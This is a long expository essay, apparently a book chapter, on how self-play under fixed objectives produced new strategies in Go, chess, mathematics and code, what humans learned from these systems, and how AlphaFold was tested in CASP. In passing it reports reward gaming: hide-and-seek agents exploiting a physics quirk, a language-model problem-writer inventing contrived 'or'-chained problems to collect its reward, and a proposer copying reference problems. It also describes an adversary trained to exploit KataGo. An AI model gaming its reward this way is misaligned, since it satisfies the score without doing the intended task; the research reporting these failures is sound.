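The early 3-3 invasion is stronger evidence because the programs played it repeatedly and experts could test it. Players often claim a corner with a stone on the star point, on the fourth line from each edge. The opponent can invade underneath it, on the third line from each edge, and take the corner, but the defender gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Experts had long thought that in the opening the wall was worth far more than the corner. Lin (2017) writes in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* that an early invasion would once have been ridiculed.

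AlphaGo Master played an early 3-3 invasion in two of its 60 games against professionals. It also left out the last exchanges of the textbook sequence, which secure the corner but strengthen the opponent's wall. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017), co-written by Fan Hui, the champion AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, explains that this left the corner slightly less secure but gave the opponent only moderate influence, and that the invader could still escape or finish the sequence later. The American Go Association reported that the professional Michael Redmond counted about 40 early 3-3 invasions in a later series of 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself.

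AlphaGo Zero learned to play this invasion without seeing any human games. After 47 hours of training, a 3-3 invasion was its most frequent corner sequence, and it later preferred a variation that was new to experts. It also learned many standard sequences that people had worked out over centuries. Human beginners learn ladders (long chases across the board) early, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

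In another example from Baker and Fan, AlphaGo played six stones along the second line from the edge. According to a Go saying, the second line brings only defeat, because stones there surround so little. AlphaGo gained just four points of territory, but it kept its opponent's stones apart, gradually wore down their influence and won.

### AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero still relied on two features of Go: the game has no draws under the rules the program used, and its board can be rotated or reflected without changing the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) generalised the method to learn chess and shogi as well, the latter a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board. The resulting program, AlphaZero, used much the same method, but it estimated the expected result,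 counting a draw as 0, and no longer used the symmetries.

In chess, AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 44 million games against itself, which were generated on about 5,000 specialised processors. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. The Chessprogramming wiki notes criticism of the playing conditions and a possible hardware advantage for AlphaZero. For instance, each program had one minute per move, whereas tournament players usually have a budget of time for the whole game.

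A larger test answered some of this criticism. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaZero and Stockfish three hours each per game, plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong library of openings, and it still beat Stockfish with only a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. The hardware remained hard to compare because the programs ran on different kinds of chip. In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion program. In Go, it won 61% against AlphaGo Zero.

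Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before AlphaZero. But strong players had helped design how Deep Blue and Stockfish judged positions, whereas AlphaZero had to learn this from the results of games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that game-playing can be both general and strong. The method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go. AlphaZero weakens but doesn't refute the claim that fixed objectives keep systems narrow.

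Independent training runs reached similar strength, so success in these games didn't depend on one lucky random start. The method may not be as reliable on other kinds of problems.

### Sacrifices and rook pawns

Chess players conventionally measure material in points, with a pawn worth one, a knight three and a rook five. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that seems to put less weight on material than people or older engines do, and that sacrifices pieces early for gains that come much later.

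In one game from the 2017 match, AlphaZero sacrificed a knight and won material in return only twenty moves later, too far ahead for anyone to calculate every line. On move 19, it moved a rook to the centre and left the knight where Stockfish's king could capture it. Stockfish took the knight, and AlphaZero pushed the pawn on the king's-side edge of the board. By move 30 AlphaZero was a knight and two pawns behind, but it kept up the pressure on Stockfish's exposed king and undeveloped pieces. On move 39 it won a rook, which left it with a rook against a knight.

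AlphaZero advanced its king's-side rook pawn to the fourth rank in all eight published games from that match in which it played White, and pushed the pawn further in five of them. An advanced rook pawn can restrict the enemy king or open lines towards it. But DeepMind selected those games as examples, so they don't show how often AlphaZero played this way, and human players had attacked with rook pawns before. Although the match score is evidence that AlphaZero found better chess, the case that particular ideas were new rests mainly on the judgement of experts who studied its games.

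The nine-dan shogi professional Yoshiharu Habu was struck by AlphaZero's tendency to move its king to the centre of the board. This goes against shogi theory because the king looks exposed there, yet the program kept control of the game.

### Is it only recombination?

The programs only recombined moves that the rules already allowed, as people did in devising every opening. An objection that the programs therefore discovered nothing new would also imply that the history of Go theory contains no discoveries.

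Better evidence is that Go experts had to change their beliefs. Professionals knew the textbook sequence for the 3-3 invasion well, but they misjudged the invasion's value and played the last exchanges automatically. Lin calls this a blind spot and expected that books of corner sequences would have to be rewritten. By May 2017 the world champion, Ke Jie, had used the invasion in almost every recent official game. Professionals' adoption of the move is more persuasive than their praise for it because their results were at stake.

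AlphaGo supplied winning moves without any explanation, however, and people did the conceptual work of finding a general idea that accounted for them. The professional Li Zhe argued that the purpose of the invasion was to deprive the star-point stone of its base, so that the wall itself became a target. Neither AlphaGo nor its successors invented a new game or evaluated whether Go was worth playing, so these cases can't settle whether a system with a fixed objective could choose good problems.

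### What the games provided

AlphaGo Zero began without human strategy, but its designers gave it perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could work out exactly what position would follow any sequence of moves. This lookahead mattered during play as well as in training. The fully trained network had a rating of 5,185 with lookahead and 3,055 without it, the latter slightly below the version that beat Fan Hui. On this scale, a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. Unlike the rules of Go, a chemist's model of a reaction may be wrong, and looking further ahead with a wrong model can compound the error.

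Every game also ended with a definite result, but the designers had to ensure this. Human scoring rules for Go can be ambiguous if play stops before the borders of each territory are settled, so the designers trained AlphaGo Zero with a version of the rules that a computer can apply to any final position, and ended games after 722 moves. For chess and shogi, they declared very long games drawn.

These results were so easy to produce that the program could collect millions of them, whereas nobody could run 4.9 million clinical trials. Tesauro noted this advantage in 1995, when he considered using his method for robots and financial trading. A game program can generate almost unlimited experience, but a program that learns to trade may have only a fixed record of past prices.

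## How self-play raises the difficulty under an unchanged goal

A program that plays against itself has unlimited experience to learn from and an opponent that is always about as strong as it is. Every improvement in the program also improves its opponent, which creates a curriculum (a sequence of tasks that get harder as the learner gets better) without anyone designing one. AlphaGo Zero's goal throughout its training was to win, but winning on the third day meant beating a far better player than winning in the first hour did.

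Training records are the most direct evidence that self-play raises the difficulty while the goal stays the same. They show which strategies a system learned, in what order, and after how much practice. Finding out what it would have learned under a different goal requires a separate experiment.

### Autocurricula

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of Go with only one player, who tries to surround as much of the board as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge, and once the player has found it there is nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game has kept people busy for thousands of years. The paper uses the term "autocurriculum" for a sequence of challenges that arises in this way, as learners adapt to one another.

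On their account, the learner doesn't need a reward for novelty. It keeps doing whatever currently works best, and it ends up trying new things because its rivals keep finding answers to the old ones. If that is right, a learner doesn't have to seek novelty for its own sake wherever competition keeps producing new problems, though they warn that nothing guarantees competition will do so.

The clearest record of an autocurriculum comes from OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Up to three hiders and three seekers played in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders scored +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored.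 Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they earned nothing for doing so.

| Strategy | Games played before it appeared (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build forts out of boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | 110 million |
| Seekers ride boxes to the forts | 380 million |
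| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

The seekers then learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the fort. The researchers had expected the game to end with the locked ramps. Surfing worked because a quirk in the simulator let an agent push itself along without touching the ground, and a box it was gripping moved with it.

The scoring rule stayed the same through all six stages, but the designers' other choices strongly affected how far training progressed. Fewer stages appeared when they varied the rooms and objects less from game to game, and training never reached the ramp defence when they used much smaller batches of experience for each update. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this world allows only a limited number of strategies and will probably never produce a seventh stage.

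The researchers compared the hide-and-seek agents with others rewarded for reaching situations they had rarely seen. These novelty-seeking agents moved boxes often when the algorithm measured novelty only by the boxes' positions, but much less when it used everything the agents could observe. People therefore had to choose the interesting features by hand, as they do in novelty search. But moving boxes is only a rough measure of useful behaviour, and the advantage of hide-and-seek was less clear in further tests. Practice at the game helped agents learn three of five new tasks, by small margins, and did not help with the other two.

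### Cycles and how a league breaks them

Self-play can also get stuck in a cycle, where each new version beats the last but the program never improves overall. Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training each new version to beat the previous one. If it starts with rock, it will learn paper, then scissors, then rock again. Leibo and colleagues point out that the same can happen in more complex games if a program loses the ability to beat its older versions, so successful systems usually train against a large and varied set of those versions.

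Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, asked how common such cycles are in games that people actually play. They proved that if each player can send the other $n$ bits of information through their moves while either of them can still win, the game contains a cycle of at least $2^n$ strategies (rounded down). The proof constructs these strategies and gives each one a number. Each player first uses moves to signal the number of their strategy and reads their opponent's number. Both then look up in a shared table who is supposed to win, and play accordingly. In noughts and crosses, players can send 5.58 bits, which gives a cycle of at least 47 strategies. In Go, each player can use half the board to send about 1,000 bits, which gives a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

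Nobody would play like this, since one side loses on purpose. The theorem shows that enormous cycles exist, but not that training will fall into them. To investigate that, Czarnecki and his co-authors ran experiments on nine games. For most of the games, they generated about a thousand computer players of varying strength and recorded who beat whom. Cycles were most common among middling players and rarer among the very weak and the very strong, which is the spinning-top shape in the paper's title. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) later found the same shape in real-world chess.

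They then simulated training with a population of players, repeatedly replacing the oldest player with the weakest available one that could beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Above a critical size, which differed between games, the population nearly always reached the strongest player. In an artificial game made up entirely of cycles, no population was large enough.

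AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used a population of this kind, called a league. Its agents trained against a range of agents from earlier in training and against "exploiters", which didn't need to play well in general, only to expose weaknesses that the other agents then had to fix. A result by Czarnecki and colleagues helps explain why this can work. They sorted strategies into levels, each with its own mix of styles, and proved that any strategy that beats every style at one level must belong to a higher level. Variety among opponents can therefore be essential for progress, but in AlphaStar's case the designers arranged that variety, and every agent in the league was still trained to win matches.

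### Making practice problems for mathematics and code

A mathematical conjecture has no opponent, so a system needs another source of practice problems. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, makes its own. According to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, it first trains on millions of problems that software has translated into Lean. For a very hard problem, it generates millions of variants and trains on them while still trying to solve the original. According to Rute (2024), summarising an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, a variant might restrict a statement to even numbers, to rational numbers, or to numbers below some limit.

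Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems in an International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that Nature Asia (2025) equates to a silver medal. The best human contestants did better, so this wasn't a superhuman discovery, but it shows that a system can build its own curriculum outside games. The goal was as fixed as in Go, since people supplied the statement that AlphaProof had to prove.

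Other researchers have tried to do without supplied problems altogether. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short program with an input, and a computer runs it to get the correct output. The solver then has to work out the output, a possible input or the program itself from the other parts. If $\bar r$ is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

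$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75, and one it gets right in six earns 0.25. Tasks that it always or never solves earn nothing. As the solver improves, a task that used to earn a high reward earns less, so the proposer has to find harder ones.

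Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points from this training. The 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on programs. "Zero data" means that people supplied no training tasks, but the model had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a negotiation game. At three points in training, the model won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself. A model that had stopped learning would also win about half, so these figures alone are not evidence of progress. The evidence is that one model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Other models gained less, and one that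 had already trained heavily on reasoning gained only 1.4 points.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model against an opponent that never changed. Its win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, compared with 50.9% in self-play, but its reasoning improved less. Once it had found ways to exploit that opponent, training gave it little incentive to learn anything else. This comparison is stronger evidence for an autocurriculum than any single training record, because the goal was the same in both cases and only the opponent differed.

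### Why the gains level off

The proposer can also learn to write bad problems. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a system much like Absolute Zero's, in which the solver predicts what a program will print. The model's accuracy began at about 14%. With a filter that admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice, it reached 67% to 71%. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried.

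Training collapsed in two ways. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with its own other attempts, it soon settled on the same wrong answers every time. When it had to match the true output, the training pool filled up with programs that had no single true output, such as ones that depended on random details of how Python stores data. Even the best filtered run improved quickly for only 160 steps, improved more slowly until about step 440, and then stopped improving. In another filtered run, fewer than 1% of the proposed tasks were still suitable for training late in the run.

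Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found a partial remedy. They began with 3,323 Lean problems, from school to undergraduate level, and had one model write an easier, related problem for each one the solver hadn't yet solved. When its reward depended only on difficulty, this model came to write long, contrived statements, more than 80% of which ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". These problems were hard enough to earn a reward, but the solver learned little from them. The researchers added a "Guide", another copy of the model, which scored each problem for clarity and for relevance to the unsolved problem.

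They estimated that, with unlimited training, the system would solve 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. That difference is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in their estimates. The gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was clearer, at about 7%. The 7-billion-parameter solver eventually solved more of the problems than a model almost a hundred times larger, but the larger model had four attempts at each problem, while the small system made 6.3 million attempts in all and learned from them.

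Two of their other tests concern how much freedom the problem-writer needs. In one, the problem-writer kept writing problems but could no longer learn, as in AlphaProof. The solver soon mastered everything it produced, though this version still beat ordinary reinforcement learning. In the other, the problem-writer could learn but did not see the unsolved targets and had no Guide. It produced plenty of difficult problems, but the solver did no better on the targets than with no extra problems.

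*CompassPlay* (2026) also ties practice to a goal, by rewarding the proposer for tasks that push the solver in the same direction as a set of reference problems would. It improved on Absolute Zero's average scores in both coding and mathematics. In Lean, however, the proposer could learn to copy the reference problems it saw. The researchers reduced the copying by giving extra weight to novelty, one term in a human-written score, and the system then matched the coverage of a difficulty-based method with 40% less computing time.

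### The weakness in KataGo

Self-play can also leave serious weaknesses in a system that is otherwise far stronger than any human. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. This adversary won more than 97% of its games when KataGo played at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

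The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. Amateurs can easily beat the adversary, and human experts have learned to use its strategy. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists several other superhuman programs with the same weakness, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

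KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so the results form a loop. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that cycles fade among very strong players. The loop may instead mean that KataGo is much further from perfect play than its record against humans suggests, since nobody can exploit a perfect player. Czarnecki's team also built most of their samples from standard search programs, so these samples would be unlikely to include an opponent designed to exploit one particular player.

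Attempts to repair the weakness have helped only in part. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The new versions coped well with the original adversary, but a retrained one won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched heavily.
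- The researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, then won 81% of its games at a moderate level of search.
- They trained a program with a different kind of neural network, and it had the same weakness.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that faces only opponents with its own style of play may never reach the positions where that style fails. They haven't proved this, and the failure of the first two defences suggests that exposing the program to those positions isn't enough to remove the weakness.

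The adversary, however, had the same fixed objective as KataGo, to win at Go, and it found the weakness because it had a different opponent. The weakness is a good reason to be wary of strategies that programs have tried only against copies of themselves, but it doesn't discredit discoveries such as the early 3-3 invasion, which professionals have tested in their own games.

### Generated tasks and chosen goals

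One can read these results as showing that agents don't need to choose their own goals, since agents in Go and hide-and-seek kept finding new strategies under a score they couldn't change. A defender of open-endedness can reply that the new strategies came mainly from a steady supply of new tasks, which the rules of a two-player game provide by including an opponent. Leibo's solitary player, who has no opponent, only lines the edge of the board.

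The reply is right about the need for new tasks. In *SPIRAL*, progress slowed when the opponent never changed, and in Bailey's experiment it slowed when the problem-writer stopped learning. But a system can generate tasks without choosing its goals. Absolute Zero's proposer, for example, decides which programs to write but can't change the formula that rewards it. And in Bailey's experiment, the problem-writer with the most freedom was the least useful. That test isn't conclusive, because it counted only progress on problems that people had picked, and a freer system might have learned some mathematics that the test couldn't detect.

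Self-play needs an evaluator that can score tasks nobody has thought of yet, using little time and compute. The rules of Go can score any finished game, and Lean can check a proof of any statement written in it. Laboratory tests are too slow for this kind of training. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) gives the ease of automatic checking as one of the motives for using self-play with language models.

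Lean accepts any correct proof, even of a pointless statement, so Bailey's problem-writer could earn rewards for its strings of alternatives. To stop this, the researchers read the generated problems for flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions until it gave such problems lower scores.

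## Whether human players could learn from the machines

A program can beat every human at Go without people learning anything from it. It may win only because it examines thousands of positions before each move, which nobody can imitate. But if it wins partly because it judges positions better, people may learn some of that judgement and use it without the machine. The difference matters because Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness requires results to be learnable as well as new.

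### Better moves in professional Go

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, studied 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. They compared each one with the move that Leela Zero, a free superhuman program, would have made in the same position. For move $k$, the gap is

$$\Delta_k = V(\text{position after the program's move}) - V(\text{position after the player's move}),$$

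where $V$ is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If it estimates 54% after its own move and 51% after the professional's, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points.

Between AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, professionals could study AlphaGo's published games, but the gap hardly changed. Some had already adopted the early 3-3 invasion by then, so copying a few striking moves evidently did little to improve average play. After October 2017 the gap narrowed markedly. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first 50 moves of a game, with none visible between moves 51 and 140.

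Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning and not from its actions alone. That is one plausible reading, since Leela Zero and the teaching tools that followed it show how each possible move changes the chance of winning and how the program would reply. But the tools also gave players a recommended move for any position they entered, whereas previously they had only a limited set of games to learn from. The study can't separate the effect of better explanations from the effect of having many more answers.

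Professionals also trained with Leela Zero, the program used to evaluate their moves, so a smaller gap might partly mean that they had learned to choose the moves it favors. Shin and colleagues point out that winners had smaller gaps than losers, which is largely a matter of arithmetic. A loser's estimated chance of winning starts near 50% and ends near zero, so the loser's moves must have given up more. Leela Zero's strength is more reassuring. It plays far better than any professional, so its choices are a reasonable standard.

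### Did AI cause the improvement?

A before-and-after comparison can't show on its own that players learned from the machines. Shin and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between players, so the improvement isn't simply due to weaker players leaving. But anything else that changed for all professionals in late 2017, such as how hard they studied openings, would produce the same pattern.

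Some professionals were doing military service when the programs became available and could not train with them. These players did not improve, which makes a general trend in Go a less likely explanation for other professionals' improvement. The comparison isn't clean, though, because soldiers probably also had less time to practise and fewer strong opponents.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes another study of Go, by Choi and colleagues, in which players' decisions improved by about two percentage points within two years of a free program's release. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. It also compares chess players in the 1980s, when West Germans had chess computers and Soviet players mostly did not. The West Germans improved more, although the early machines played only at expert level and had little to offer elite players. So people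 can improve by practising with a machine whose play contains nothing new to the best players.

Elite chess shows no jump like the one in Go. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades and no significant effect so far from neural-network engines. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style". Both can be true, since a player can change style without making better moves on average. Chess professionals had also trained with superhuman engines for well over a decade before AlphaZero, so they may have had less left to gain than Go professionals.

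### Copying and new moves

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, cites later work by Shin and others that found a clear spike in new opening variations after AlphaGo. Bilalić and colleagues add that, in the same work, more novelty was associated with better decisions. This suggests that players did more than repeat AlphaGo's games. But a move new to human play could still come straight from a program the player consulted at home, and game records don't show where the player found it.

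Some evidence suggests that players were copying the machines. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The improvement was also confined to the opening, where similar positions recur and memorised answers are most useful. Shin and colleagues found no gain in the middle game, where players have to apply principles to unfamiliar positions. They suggest that these positions may be too complex and varied for people to extract general principles.

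### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

People would have more trouble learning from AlphaZero if it judged positions in terms that had nothing in common with theirs. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, investigated this with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik as a co-author. They collected human chess concepts that a computer can calculate, such as how freely the pieces can move, whether a player threatens checkmate, and the overall score that the engine Stockfish gives a position. Then they tried to predict each concept from the activity inside AlphaZero's network:

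$$\hat c = w\cdot z + b.$$

Here $z$ is the list of 16,384 numbers that one layer of the network produces for a position, and $w$ is a list of weights, most of them zero. The researchers fitted $w$ and $b$ on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested the formula on others. They kept the formula simple because a complicated one might compute the concept itself rather than detect it in the network. They repeated this for every layer at many stages of training.

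Many concepts were present in the network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. By 64,000 of the million training steps, the formula could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's score. Predictions of many concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, about when the network's choice of opening moves changed rapidly. Early in training, the network's estimate of who would win depended mainly on material, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run gave very similar results.

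Some concepts never appeared clearly, especially ones about pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect this was partly because they favored weights that were mostly zero. They also warn that the method detects only correlation, so a concept can be present in the network without affecting its moves. The method can find only concepts that people have already defined, so it can't reveal new ones that AlphaZero has learned.

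### Extracting concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for that missing knowledge without naming it in advance. When AlphaZero searches, it settles on one line of play and rejects others. They assumed that some concept explains the preference and that a direction $v$ in the network's activity represents it. To find $v$, they solved

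$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every step } t,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ is the activity after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ is the activity at the same point in a rejected one. The concept must therefore be at least as strong all along the chosen line. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the entries, keeps $v$ as simple as possible.

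This produced many candidates, some of them familiar ideas and some that fitted only one position. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in several ways:

- They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favoured ideas that it had learned late in training.
- They tested whether each concept was teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained on some examples and then faced others. It learned much more from them than from random positions out of AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
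- They tested novelty by trying to rebuild $v$ from patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always rebuilt it more accurately, which removed another 27.1% of those left.

The novelty test compares how AlphaZero's network represents samples of 17,184 positions from each source. A concept that passes is less likely to be common in human play, but passing doesn't show that no player ever thought of it.

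One surviving concept involves a bishop move. In the test position, a grandmaster chose to develop the bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had picked. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, which is the purpose of the seemingly pointless detour. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas without that pawn move White would be lost. Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens are both old ideas, but the way AlphaZero combined them surprised the grandmaster.

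### Four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, thanks the participants by name: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, without being scored, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

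| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles and any set of changes that fits these results has a standard error of at least about 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The gain is probably still more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the published error were correct.

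The bigger problem is that the study had no control group. No grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, or simply tried a second set of puzzles, before the final test. After seeing a dozen solutions, a strong player might realise that the right answer is usually an odd-looking move and start searching for one. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge this possibility but argue that world-class players already look for such moves. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they included a comparison with random positions. The same comparison with people would have helped show whether the grandmasters had learned a concept or just what kind of puzzle to expect.

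The scoring may also have missed some learning, because in the final stage grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Nobody tested whether the lessons lasted or helped the grandmasters win games.

### Has play become more uniform?

If everyone learns from the same few programs, they may all end up playing alike. Beheim examined 118,348 games of Go between people from 1600 to 2024 and measured the variety of their first two moves as

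$$D=e^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of games that begin with opening $i$. Ten equally common openings give $D=10$, and $D$ falls towards 1 as a single opening takes over.

Variety had been falling since the 1980s and reached its lowest point in 2012, before AlphaGo existed. It rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. Openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. The long decline coincided with many small communities of players merging into a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, concludes that anyone who blames AI for convergence must separate the effect of AI from the effect of the networks through which it reached players.

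Two moves are a narrow basis for judging a whole game, since much of what players took from AlphaGo, including the 3-3 invasion, usually comes later. Beheim found a similar spike and return in moves three to five. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how strongly the parts of a whole position depend on one another. Since AI arrived, professionals have sustained more interdependent positions, closer to those of the programs. This suggests that AI influenced more than memorised openings. But the measure is highest among beginners, whose games are full of local fights, so the increase isn't direct evidence of greater skill.

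The best evidence that AI feedback reduces variety comes from online chess. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) compared the variety of openings on a platform just before and after changes to its AI analysis feature, using changes to unrelated features as a control. It found that variety fell as players gained more experience with AI analysis. Of the chess experts surveyed in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% thought that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style. In Go, however, new variations became more common for a while, so AI may first widen the range of moves that people try and later narrow it as they settle on the ones the programs rate highest.

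### What uptake adds to the demonstrations

The grandmaster study comes close to directly testing learnability as Hughes and colleagues define it, because it measures whether seeing some of AlphaZero's choices helps an observer predict others. It doesn't test the other half of their definition, whether the system keeps producing new ideas, because AlphaZero had already finished training.

Studying AlphaZero's games doesn't give a person its speed of calculation, so if people play better afterwards, part of its advantage must have been knowledge they could use. Nobody knows how large that part is. Schut and colleagues selected concepts that could be taught and discarded nearly all the others. In Go, the measured gains stopped after about 50 moves.

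AlphaZero's training rewarded it only for good results, not for being original or easy to understand. Yet many human concepts appeared in its network, and experts could apparently learn some of its less familiar ideas. In these games, a fixed objective was enough to produce results that people could learn from. But chess and Go players already had centuries of theory, which gave them most of the concepts they needed to understand the new moves. Researchers in a younger field might find a machine's discoveries much harder to learn from.

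## AlphaFold: a blind test of prediction

Checking a program's prediction of a protein's shape requires measuring the real molecule, which can take years, because there is no set of rules to check it against. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, still outperformed every rival method on a human-specified objective because biologists had already measured a huge number of proteins.

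### The folding problem

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids is now easy, and databases hold billions of sequences. Finding the shape is much harder. It takes months to years per protein, and experimenters had found the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021). Decades of work had covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, 2021).

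For more than 50 years, researchers tried to work out the shape from the sequence alone. Some simulated the physical forces between atoms, but this took too much computation even for moderately sized proteins. Others looked for evolutionary clues in the slightly different versions of a protein that related species carry. Suppose a bulky amino acid at position 20 fits against a small one at position 85. If a mutation replaces the bulky one with a smaller one, a second mutation that puts a larger one at position 85 may restore the fit. When two positions keep changing together across many species, they probably touch in the folded protein, however far apart they are along the chain.

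### How CASP works

Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) has tested these methods. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters know but haven't published. Teams send in predictions, and independent assessors score them without knowing who made them, as *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* explains.

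The secrecy matters because a team that tests its program on known structures can easily fool itself. It changes a setting, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats this a few hundred times. The program may then suit those proteins but do no better than before on others. In CASP, teams can't tune their programs to the test proteins because they don't have the answers.

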